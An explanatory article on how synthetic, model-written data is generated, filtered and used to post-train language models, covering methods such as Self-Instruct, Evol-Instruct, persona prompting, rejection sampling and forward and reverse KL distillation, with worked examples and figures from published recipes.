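# Synthetic data in the post-training and alignment of language models

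## What synthetic data is and where it enters training

Synthetic data is text that a model has written, rewritten or labelled and that developers use to train language models. A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), based on the text so far. Until about 2022, people wrote nearly all the text these models learned from. They also wrote the example answers and made the quality judgements that turned a raw text predictor into an assistant. By 2026, models supplied most of the example answers in published training recipes, many of the quality judgements, and a growing share of the general training text.

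The post-training researcher Nathan Lambert defines synthetic data broadly in *Lecture 7* of his published course, as any training data that another AI model generated "in some part". This includes a real person's question paired with a model's answer, and two human-written answers paired with a model's judgment of which is better. Calling a dataset synthetic is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows which part the model supplied.

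### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own kind of data. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released the data for every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model trains on an enormous body of text, and at each position it receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The text supplies the correct token, so nobody has to label anything. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from web pages and other crawled material, including academic PDFs. Developers call the result a base model. It has learned a good deal about medicines, but it may follow a question about one with three more questions, as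 a forum page would.

Midtraining keeps the same penalty but changes the text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the word has no standard definition. Their working definition is an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than what follows, that mixes specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions with more of the general text. The mixing seems to matter, because small models that they switched entirely to code or mathematics were worse at those subjects after fine-tuning than models given the mixture, and forgot more of the general text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth as many as its pretraining.

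Post-training is everything after that. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November, credits the term to OpenAI, which brought it into wide use with GPT-4 in 2023. It has three main methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with example answers, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. One version of Olmo 3 took about 2.27 million such examples.
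- Preference training uses preference pairs: a prompt, two answers and a label saying which is better. Developers may first train a reward model on the pairs, so that it can score any new answer, or they may adjust the language model from the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimization. Olmo 3 used 200,000 pairs.
- Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score answers. The model writes several attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the "verifiable" kind, the score comes from a verifier such as a known answer or a unit test, which is a small program that checks whether code works.

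The later stages use far less prepared data, but they now take a lot of computing. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing is divided. Pretraining's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training's share rises from 5% to 55%. These estimates come from outside the companies, and the latest quarters are projections. The shift toward post-training is still plausible, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own training text, and a single attempt at a software task can run for more than an hour.

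### The forms synthetic data takes

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) represents each item of post-training data as a triple (x, y, s), where x is a prompt, y is a set of candidate answers and s is the signal used to judge them. A model can supply any of the three, producing synthetic prompts, answers or labels. A fourth form of synthetic data is the critique, a written comment on a draft answer. Developers often use the critique to improve the draft, then train the student model only on the improved version.

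Two more forms fall outside the triple because they are not exchanges with a user. The first is documents (articles, stories or reports) that a model writes to train another model. The second is existing human text that a model rephrases, for example by turning a rambling web page into questions and answers.

Prompts can also be more or less synthetic. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project to build open training data for reasoning models, distinguishes questions that a model invents from little or nothing, questions that a model draws from an existing text, and questions that people wrote on forums or for contests. The project then had a model answer all of them, even where a human answer already existed. Much of what is called synthetic data likewise consists of human questions with model-written answers.

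The model that produces the data or the scores is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. Training a student on a teacher's output is called distillation. In the strict sense, this means matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but the word is also used loosely for copying the teacher's answers. The teacher need not be the bigger model. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a recipe with several teacher-student arrangements. In one, the student trained on about 370,000 conversations, generated by another company's model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in which an agent carries out tasks at a computer's command line. Later, more than ten specialist teachers that NVIDIA had trained gave token-by-token guidance on text the student was writing. This second arrangement is on-policy, meaning that the text comes from the model being trained.

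### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone taking lisinopril for blood pressure asks an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. In a decent answer, the assistant explains that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist first.

In pretraining, the relevant knowledge might be on a pharmacy's web page, between a cookie notice and some advertising. A model can rewrite that page as clean prose, keeping the pharmacist's facts but putting them in its own words.

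Midtraining data can include comprehension questions and answers that a model has written from an encyclopedia passage, such as one on ibuprofen. Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B to write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and included 3 billion tokens of them in their midtraining mix. A developer might also add model-written articles about how an assistant should handle medical questions, and why. Synthetic data can make up more than half of the mix. The sources that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic total about 57.5 billion of their 100 billion midtraining tokens. This slightly overstates the model-written share, because 5 billion of those tokens come from Flan, a collection made by putting existing test questions into templates.

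In SFT, the question may come from a real user, or a developer may give a model a persona, such as a retired bus driver with high blood pressure, and have it write a question that person would ask. A teacher model then writes the answer. A model can then critique the answer against a written principle, such as naming the risk without frightening the reader, and revise it. This critique and revision is half of the method called Constitutional AI. Another model may then check the result and discard it if the advice is wrong.

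Preference training needs a second answer, for instance one that calls the combination perfectly safe. A judge model compares the two and picks the better one. Instead of using a judge, Ettinger and colleagues labeled the answers by model size, taking the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion.

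In reinforcement learning, the student answers the question itself, several times. No program can check advice of this kind, so developers may have a model write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "names the interaction", and have a judge model score each attempt against it. If the user had asked how many millilitres of syrup a 14-kilogram child needs, at 10 milligrams per kilogram and 20 milligrams per millilitre, a program could check each attempt by comparing its number with the correct answer, 7.

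In this example, if the teacher wrongly treats ibuprofen as harmless, that error can enter training through the rewritten page, the SFT answer and the rubric. A judge from the same model family may well miss it each time.

### From human to synthetic post-training data

OpenAI's InstructGPT, in March 2022, was the first widely copied post-training recipe. People wrote the demonstrations for SFT and compared the answers used to train the reward model.

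A year later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheap an alternative could be. The Stanford group gave 175 human-written instructions and answers as examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 more for under $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this data. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was limited, since the five student authors were the judges and it covered only single-turn requests. Alpaca also learned to give short answers like those of text-davinci-003, and it made things up more often. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital changed in 1974.

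*Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of Lambert's book on post-training, places the turning point at GPT-4-class models. According to Lambert, earlier models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 were too unreliable to write training data or supervise its production. GPT-4 and its successors could do both, and could judge other models' answers with some consistency. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measured threshold, though Alpaca's mix of fluency and error is consistent with it. Price also favoured using models. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. Song adds that human raters often disagree on hard reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what anyone can learn from their labels.

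The datasets then grew quickly. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open post-training recipe, used 939,344 SFT prompts. Expert workers wrote 9,500 of them, 100,000 came from logs of real users talking to GPT-4, and GPT-4o wrote roughly 285,000 problems and instructions based on personas. OpenThoughts 3 followed in June 2025 with 1.2 million examples, all answered by one teacher model, QwQ-32B. The token totals below are Lambert's round figures, and the last column is simple division.

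| Dataset | Year | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2023 | 52,000 | about 10 million | about 190 |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | 939,344 | about 500 million | about 530 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 2025 | 1.2 million | about 10 billion | about 8,300 |

From Alpaca to OpenThoughts 3, the number of tokens grew a thousandfold but the number of examples only about twenty-threefold. Most of the added text is the teacher model's answers, which are longer because a reasoning model is trained on pages of working before each conclusion. The number of examples also overstates the variety of questions, because Guha and colleagues sampled many answers to each one. Ettinger and colleagues, who reused the data, mention a sixteenfold repetition of questions in the mathematics portion. If that ratio held throughout, OpenThoughts 3 would contain about 75,000 distinct questions, not vastly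 more than Alpaca.

Parts of the pipeline still depend on human work. Lambert judges that models now write most SFT answers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Leading companies still pay for human preference labels and guard them as an advantage, even though academic studies find synthetic ones comparable. People also still have to create the benchmarks and known answers used to evaluate the models.

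### Two senses of "replace"

When people ask whether synthetic data can replace human data, they may mean either of two things. The first is whether models can replace the people hired to write demonstrations and compare responses for post-training. This work involves thousands or millions of examples, and the test is whether a model does it as well as the person it replaces.

The second is the replacement of human-written text in pretraining, which involves trillions of tokens and has a different motive. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents synthetic text as a response to the exhaustion of usable real-world data, and cites two trillion rephrased tokens in a single corpus, Nemotron-CC. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion are web text rephrased by the data company DatologyAI.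 *It's All Training* (2026) trains small models in one pass, without separate stages, on a fully synthetic corpus expanded from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

All three cases start from something a person wrote, so synthetic data has so far replaced only the wording and increased the volume. Success in the first sense is also weak evidence of success in the second. Alpaca could learn to behave like an assistant from 52,000 machine-written examples because LLaMA, the model it was built on, had already been trained on an enormous quantity of human text. What Alpaca could tell a patient about ibuprofen came mainly from that text.

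## Writing and filtering prompts and answers

An SFT dataset needs answers worth imitating and prompts that cover what users will ask. Models can generate as many of both as developers want, but they repeat themselves, drift towards easy and familiar requests, and get some answers wrong. Developers therefore spend much of their effort varying the prompts and removing bad examples.

### Growing prompts from a few seeds

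Alpaca's method for producing prompts came from Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one example of the task done, and put them in a pool. GPT-3, a base model with no training in following instructions, then enlarged the pool through a loop:

1. A script draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model from earlier rounds. The model reads them as a list and continues it with new instructions.
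2. The model labels each new instruction as a classification task (one with a small set of possible answers) or not, after reading 31 labelled examples.
3. The model writes an example of the task. Normally it writes an input and then an output. For classification it picks the answer first and writes an input to match, because the normal order gave lopsided data. For a task about spotting grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences.
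4. A filter drops instructions that are too long, too short, too similar to one already in the pool, or about images and graphs, which the model could not process. It also drops examples whose output repeats the input, and examples that give one input two different outputs. The survivors join the pool and the loop starts again.

The similarity test uses a score called ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has c words and the texts have m and n words, the score is usually 2c/(m + n). Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already there. "Write a poem about a dog" and "Write a poem about a cat" share five of six words and score 0.83, so if one is in the pool, the filter rejects the other. "Suggest a name for my new puppy" and "What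 should I call my new dog" mean the same thing but score only 0.29, so the filter keeps both.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples by hand. The instruction made sense in 92% of them, but the output was acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the example was acceptable in 54%.

Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 (ROUGE-L again, this time against reference answers and out of 100). An early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 mostly rambled and ran on past the point where it should have stopped, and even a wrong answer in the right format can teach a model to answer and then stop. Correct answers helped more, however. When Wang and colleagues had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs, the model trained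 on them did 10% better in human ratings. Adding instructions beyond about 16,000 made little difference.

### Harder and more varied prompts

Prompts generated from seeds tend to resemble the seeds, and most of them are easy. *WizardLM* (2023) also found few difficult requests among the human prompts in shared ChatGPT conversations. Its method, Evol-Instruct, has a model rewrite existing prompts over several rounds. For each prompt, a script picks one of six operations at random. Five make the prompt harder, by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general terms with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or attaching complicated input such as code. For example, adding a constraint to "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" might append "if I also take a water pill and need relief for only three days". The sixth operation writes a new and rarer prompt in the same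 field. Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, because a dataset full of extremely complex prompts would make the student worse at ordinary ones.

The pipeline discards a rewrite if ChatGPT finds that it adds nothing to the original, if it copies phrases from the rewriting instructions, or if the answer to it is only punctuation and filler words. It also discards a rewrite if the answer contains "sorry" and runs to fewer than 80 words. The pipeline then tries again to rewrite the original prompt. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 prompts into about 250,000, including the originals. Four rounds allow at most 208,000 rewrites, so the filter must have rejected only roughly 5% of them. The "sorry" rule removes prompts that the teacher briefly declines as well as prompts it cannot answer, so the student is trained on few short refusals.

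To test the evolved prompts, the researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of them and compared it with Vicuna, the same base model trained on 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users. ChatGPT wrote the answers in both training sets, so this was mainly a comparison of prompts. Human judges preferred the model trained on evolved prompts by 12.4 percentage points on a 218-prompt test that the researchers had built, and by 3.8 points on Vicuna's 80-prompt test. I would put more weight on the smaller margin, because the researchers didn't build that test.

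Adding a persona to a prompt is a way to get more varied data. Asking a model a thousand times for "a maths problem" gives variations on a few problems, and Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, argue that neither seed examples nor lists of topics can grow far enough to fix this. When they add a removal driver to the request, the model writes a problem about fuel and mileage, and when they add a chemist, it writes one about reaction rates. To collect personas, they showed a model pages of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write or like each one. This rarely produced some kinds of people, such as young children, so they also had the model list people close to each persona, such as a nurse's patient, over six rounds. After removing near-duplicates, they had just over a billion personas.

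A 7-billion-parameter model trained on persona-based maths problems reached 65% on MATH, a set of competition problems, matching a GPT-4 Turbo preview. This result shows that the training problems were useful, but it doesn't show whether they were as varied as problems written by people. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan measured variety and repetition of wording directly in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, and found that persona-driven prompts were significantly less diverse than prompts written by people.

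*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates prompts without seeds or personas. Chat models are trained on text in which special markers show where the user's message begins and ends. *Magpie* gave Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a model continues the text it is given, it wrote a plausible user message. The researchers then gave the model that message as a normal prompt and collected its answer. They produced 3 million pairs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter version.

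Magpie fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 filtered pairs from the larger teacher. In a GPT-judged comparison that corrects for answer length, the resulting model beat GPT-4 Turbo 25.1% of the time. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 8B won 22.9% of the time, a model trained on 652,000 real users' conversations 14.6%, and one trained on 100,000 Self-Instruct examples 7.2%. The Magpie model did worse than Meta's on grade-school maths, with 47.9% correct against 71.7%. More than half of the sampled prompts were requests for information, and few involved reasoning. Adding 150,000 prompts on maths, code and reasoning raised the maths score to 63.1%. A developer using Magpie therefore still has to choose the mix of subjects.

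In all of these methods, a model writes the answers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, instead used human-written web documents as the answers and had a model write an instruction that each document might answer. The same model then picked the best pairs for training. On the Alpaca leaderboard, the model produced after two rounds beat every other LLaMA-based model that had not been trained on a stronger model's outputs.

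### Choosing among answers

Because a teacher's first answer is often not its best, rejection sampling has the teacher generate several answers to the same prompt. A scorer rates them, and the developer keeps the highest-rated one, or none if all fall below a threshold. If each answer has an independent probability p of being acceptable, the chance that at least one of k answers is acceptable is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.5, this chance rises from 50% with one answer to about 94% with four. In practice, the answers are less independent, because a teacher that misinterprets a question tends to do so every time.

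The scorer may be a verifier, a reward model or a judge model. A raw reward score can be misleading because some prompts get high scores with almost any reply. Xu and colleagues therefore also scored the base model's reply to the same prompt, and used the difference between the two scores as a sign of how much a model could learn from the example. They also had Llama 3 8B grade the prompts for quality and difficulty.

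Filtering improved the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo more with the larger teacher's data than with the smaller teacher's. With 300,000 examples in each set, it raised the rate from 21.7% to 25.1% with the larger teacher's data and from 22.0% to 22.7% with the smaller teacher's. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, filtering the smaller teacher's data lowered the score from 15.8% to 14.9%.

### Duplicates and leaked test questions

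Removing exact copies is simple, but finding near-copies is harder because a billion items form about 500 million billion pairs. MinHash avoids comparing every pair by reducing each text to a short signature, built so that texts sharing most of their words are likely to have matching signatures. Ge and colleagues used it to remove personas with a similarity above 0.9. They then ran a second pass with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. This method can catch the two puppy questions that ROUGE-L missed. They suggest a much stricter cutoff, such as 0.5, when a developer needs only a million items and wants them as different as possible.

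Developers also have to remove test questions from the training prompts, or the finished model's scores will partly reflect memorisation. They usually check for long runs of words that a prompt shares with a benchmark. Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's newer models out of one comparison because those models had trained on recent user queries, which probably included the benchmark. A teacher model that has memorised a test problem can also reproduce it with new names and numbers, which a word-matching check will probably miss.

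### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants school-level arithmetic problems with worked solutions, and has a model of about 8 billion parameters write both. Xu and colleagues put the cost with a teacher of that size at $0.12 per 1,000 examples, with about 3% of the computing time spent on prompts and the rest on answers. The pass rate comes from *Know When To Fold 'Em* (Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan, 2026), in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote 1,000 full solutions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 742 passed every final check. The rates for duplicates and leaks below are assumptions.

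| Step | Examples left | Accepted at this step | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw raw prompts | 1,250 | – | 0.5 cents |
| Remove near-duplicates and malformed prompts | 1,010 | 81% (assumed) | 0.5 cents |
| Remove test questions | 1,000 | 99% (assumed) | 0.5 cents |
| Write one answer to each | 1,000 | – | 12.1 cents |
| Check the answers | 742 | 74% (measured) | 12.1 cents |

About 59% of the raw prompts become training examples, at a cost of 16 cents per 1,000 examples kept. That cost excludes checking, which would cost more than everything else if people did the checking.

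With four answers per prompt, the total cost rises to 47 cents and, if attempts were independent, 996 prompts would have at least one acceptable answer. The extra 254 examples cost about eight times as much each as the first 742. Drawing more prompts would be cheaper, but the developer would then collect mostly problems that the teacher solves on the first attempt. The more expensive examples are harder, and a student may need them more.

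### Complete recipes

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024, was an early case of a model with almost wholly synthetic alignment data. Tülu 3, from the same year, shows why a single percentage for "synthetic" can mislead. Its SFT prompts divide by source as follows:

| Source | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Expert workers | 1% |
| Real users' conversations with GPT-4 | 11% |
| GPT-4o, writing from personas | 30% |
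| Everything else | 58% |

In the conversations with GPT-4, people wrote the prompts and the model wrote the answers, so whether these conversations count towards the human or the synthetic share depends on whether one counts prompts or answers.

A year later, Olmo 3 took some of its SFT examples from OpenThoughts 3, which used a single teacher model. The choice of teacher matters more when more of the answers come from it. Lambert notes that large laboratories often train a big model that they never release, and use it internally to make data for the models they do release. Open projects commonly take their answers from the companies' paid models.

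### Stopping bad answers early

In the worked example, the teacher finishes 258 solutions that the developer then discards. Chowdhury and colleagues try to stop such attempts partway. Their system checks the problem before generating a solution, then checks the solution when it is half finished and again when it is complete, before passing it to a judge model. The checks are simple rules. A problem must contain a number and a question mark and have between 8 and 100 words. A half-finished solution fails if it contains an arithmetic error, a suspiciously large number or a premature final answer.

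The expected saving is the sum, over all stages, of each stage's cost multiplied by the probability that the attempt has already stopped. Stopping earlier saves more but relies on less evidence. On the 1,000 GSM8K solutions, the rules wrongly rejected 3.1% of the good ones and missed 7.4% of the bad ones. In total, they rejected 262 solutions, 23 of them good, and kept 738, 19 of them bad. If every rejection came at the halfway point, the developer would save 13% of the answer-writing cost and pay about 15 cents per 1,000 kept examples instead of 16.

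Chowdhury and colleagues report much larger token savings, including 42% on GSM8K. If every attempt uses the same number of tokens, their formula limits the saving to the share of attempts stopped early, which is about 26% here. Bad attempts may run longer than good ones, which would raise the limit. The comparison probably also inflates the savings, because the main results set five different models against a single baseline, so a model that writes shorter solutions appears to save tokens. The accuracy results have the same problem. Accuracy matched or beat the baseline in 17 of 35 cases, all from Llama, Qwen or Phi-3, while DeepSeek and Mistral fell below it on every benchmark. Stopping early is a sound idea, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

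### Selecting by usefulness

Most filters select examples for their own quality. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, ask whether a synthetic example helps the student model perform better on real data. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its error on that example. If a synthetic example's gradient points the same way as the gradient from real data, learning from it should also reduce the error on real data, at least for a small step.

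FROST keeps a running average of gradients from real examples and scores each synthetic example by the dot product of its gradient with that average. A positive score predicts that training on the example will help. Scores for single examples are noisy, so FROST first averages them over a batch and compares the result with recent batches. If the batch average falls in a moderate range, FROST keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, it removes individual examples from the batch.

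The language test fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters to turn questions into database queries, using 8,659 human-annotated examples and 34,636 synthetic ones:

| Training data | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Human-annotated only | 57.1% |
| With all synthetic data | 64.8% |
| With a random 20.4% of the synthetic data removed | 64.1% |
| With 20.4% removed by FROST | 65.7% |

Adding the synthetic data raised accuracy by 7.7 points, and filtering it added another 0.9. On a test of roughly 1,000 questions, 0.9 points is about nine questions, which could be chance. The gains were also inconsistent, since accuracy rose on the hardest group of questions but fell on the next hardest.

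Filtering mattered more where the synthetic data was bad. In a test on Meta's advertising system, which predicts purchases and sign-ups rather than text, adding all the synthetic data raised the prediction error by 0.211%. When FROST removed 36% of the synthetic data, the error was 0.096% lower than with real data alone. In an image test, Wu and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring batches gave a quick early gain but lower accuracy after 30 steps than moderate-scoring ones. A filter that keeps only the top-scoring examples may therefore sacrifice later accuracy for an early gain. The method also needs real data for the task, which a developer of a general assistant may not have for every kind of request.

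### What filters miss

Rules can miss mistakes that their writers did not anticipate. Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate their system with a problem in which downloads rise to four times 60, and the model calculates 3 × 60 = 180. The multiplication is correct, but the model has misread the question. Their system stops the attempt in the illustration, but none of the halfway rules they list clearly covers this kind of mistake. Without a known answer to compare with, a filter can let through a fluent solution to the wrong problem.

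Judge models can catch misreadings, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that scoring and filtering with language models introduces biases specific to the judge. If the judge shares the teacher's mistake, as it might in the ibuprofen example, rejection sampling may favour the wrong answer over a correct one.

Filters can only remove prompts and answers, not supply missing ones. If none of the personas used to generate prompts is a carer managing someone else's medication, no filtering threshold will produce the questions that person would ask. Strict filtering can make such gaps worse, because unusual prompts are more likely to look malformed and hard ones are more likely to end in a failed answer. A developer has to examine the whole dataset by subject, difficulty and type of user to find what is missing.

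Removing every wrong or objectionable answer does not remove the teacher model's influence, because a student model can pick up the teacher's traits from examples that pass every filter.

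## Training a student on a teacher's answers, and what else the student learns

A developer can train a student to copy its teacher's answers or to match its teacher's token probabilities, depending partly on which they can record. Both methods adjust the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's.

### Three losses

At each position in an answer, let q(v) be the teacher's probability for token v, given the prompt and the text so far, and let p(v) be the student's probability for the same token. The loss for a whole answer is the sum of the losses at each position.

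| Method | Who writes the answer | Loss at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Copying answers | Teacher | −log p(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote |
| Forward KL | Teacher | Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v)), summed over all tokens v |
| On-policy reverse KL | Student | Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all tokens v |

Training a student to copy a teacher's answers uses the same loss as pretraining, applied to text the teacher wrote. Most SFT datasets are made for this method because it needs only text, which a developer can buy even from a company that keeps its model's probabilities private.

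KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only when the two match. Suppose the teacher writes "pharmacist" where "doctor" was almost as likely. Copying the text trains the student only on "pharmacist", while forward KL also uses the probability the teacher gave "doctor". As Lambert explains, the two losses have the same target. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the copying loss equals forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. Copying is therefore a noisier way to reach the same result, but it works between any two models, whereas matching probabilities usually requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens.

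The usual loss for on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text, also swaps p and q. The swap matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Suppose an answer begins "Before you take ibuprofen, check with your", and only three words can follow. The table uses natural logarithms to compare two imperfect students.

| | pharmacist | doctor | landlord | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
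|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | – | – |
| Student A | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it penalises Student B heavily for neglecting "doctor" but barely penalises Student A for answering "landlord" three times in ten. Training with forward KL would therefore favour Student A. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's own probability, so it penalises Student A heavily for "landlord" and Student B only lightly for neglecting "doctor". Training with it would favour Student B.

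*MiniLLM* (2023) argued for reverse KL because a small student trained to cover everything its teacher might write ends up producing text the teacher never would. But when Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) compared forward KL, reverse KL and several compromises between them in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, answers became less diverse as the loss moved towards reverse KL, and the best choice depended on the task. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) adds that reverse KL can stay low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on the less likely tokens.

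Summing over the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of compute, so some developers score only the token that the student actually wrote. The score is log q(y) − log p(y). If Student A writes "landlord", the score is log(0.01/0.30), or −3.4, and training makes that word less likely. If it writes "pharmacist", the score is +0.36. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a negative score discourages a word without showing the student a better one. The update raises the probabilities of the other words in proportion to what the student already gives them, so a word that the teacher favours but the student almost never considers rises very little.

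### Errors in long answers

When a student trains on its teacher's answers, it learns to continue only text that the teacher wrote. When it answers a user, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. One mistake can leave it with text unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

Suppose a student has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake at each step, and every token after the first mistake is also bad. A 100-token answer then contains about 5 bad tokens on average, and a 1,000-token answer contains about 368, or 75 times as many in an answer ten times as long. If the student could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

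The formal version of this argument comes from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying an expert. If a learner's actions differ from the expert's at a rate ε in situations the expert would reach, its total loss over L steps can grow in proportion to εL². The DAgger algorithm can reduce this growth to εL by training the learner on the expert's actions in situations the learner itself reaches. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text.

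Lambert cautions that the bound is only an analogy for language models. It assumes that at each step the learner either agrees with the expert or doesn't, so writing "doctor" where the teacher wrote "pharmacist" would count as a mistake, even though it does the patient no harm. A language model spreads its probability over many tokens, and distillation measures the gap between student and teacher with KL or a similar loss. The bound also describes the worst case, in which the learner never recovers.

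DAgger's improvement also depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after a student's error. If a student has written "Ibuprofen is completely safe with lisinopril because", the teacher's most likely next words may continue the mistake.

The practical evidence for on-policy training is better than the theoretical case for it. Agarwal and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter teacher and students with 77 million to 800 million parameters. Compared with students trained with the usual distillation methods, on-policy students improved 2.1 times as much on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. All the students were first trained with SFT, because a teacher can give little useful feedback on incoherent text.

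Large developers took up the method in 2025 and 2026. Among leading models trained with the newer forms of distillation, Lambert cites Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2. MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each had several specialist teachers, as Nemotron 3 Ultra did. With several teachers, the loss is a weighted sum of reverse KLs. The weights can depend on the prompt, so that the maths teacher has the most weight on a maths question.

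A model can act as its own teacher if it has extra information. To train its coding model Composer 2.5, the company Cursor had a model check attempts at programming tasks against a list of common bugs and insert a hint into the text when it found one. Cursor then trained Composer to match, without the hint, the probabilities it produced with the hint.

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which a student of fixed size, trained on a fixed number of tokens, first gained from better teachers and then got worse as the teachers improved further. Those experiments used ordinary web text, so the turning point may differ when the student generates its own training text.

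### Style and ability

Early projects that trained models on ChatGPT's answers seemed to get most of its ability for very little money. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that people had shared online. On 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

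Tests with definite answers gave a different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-written factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on ChatGPT's general conversations made the models worse at factual questions and didn't improve their coding or general knowledge. It did greatly improve their style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% agreement between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers who lacked the expertise or time to check the answers probably favored that tone.

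Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that a small amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it already knows. They also warned that training a model to give answers it has no basis for may teach it to guess. Narrow imitation was an exception to the first conclusion, and worked much better than broad imitation. In their table, about 6,000 examples aimed at one kind of question closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT.

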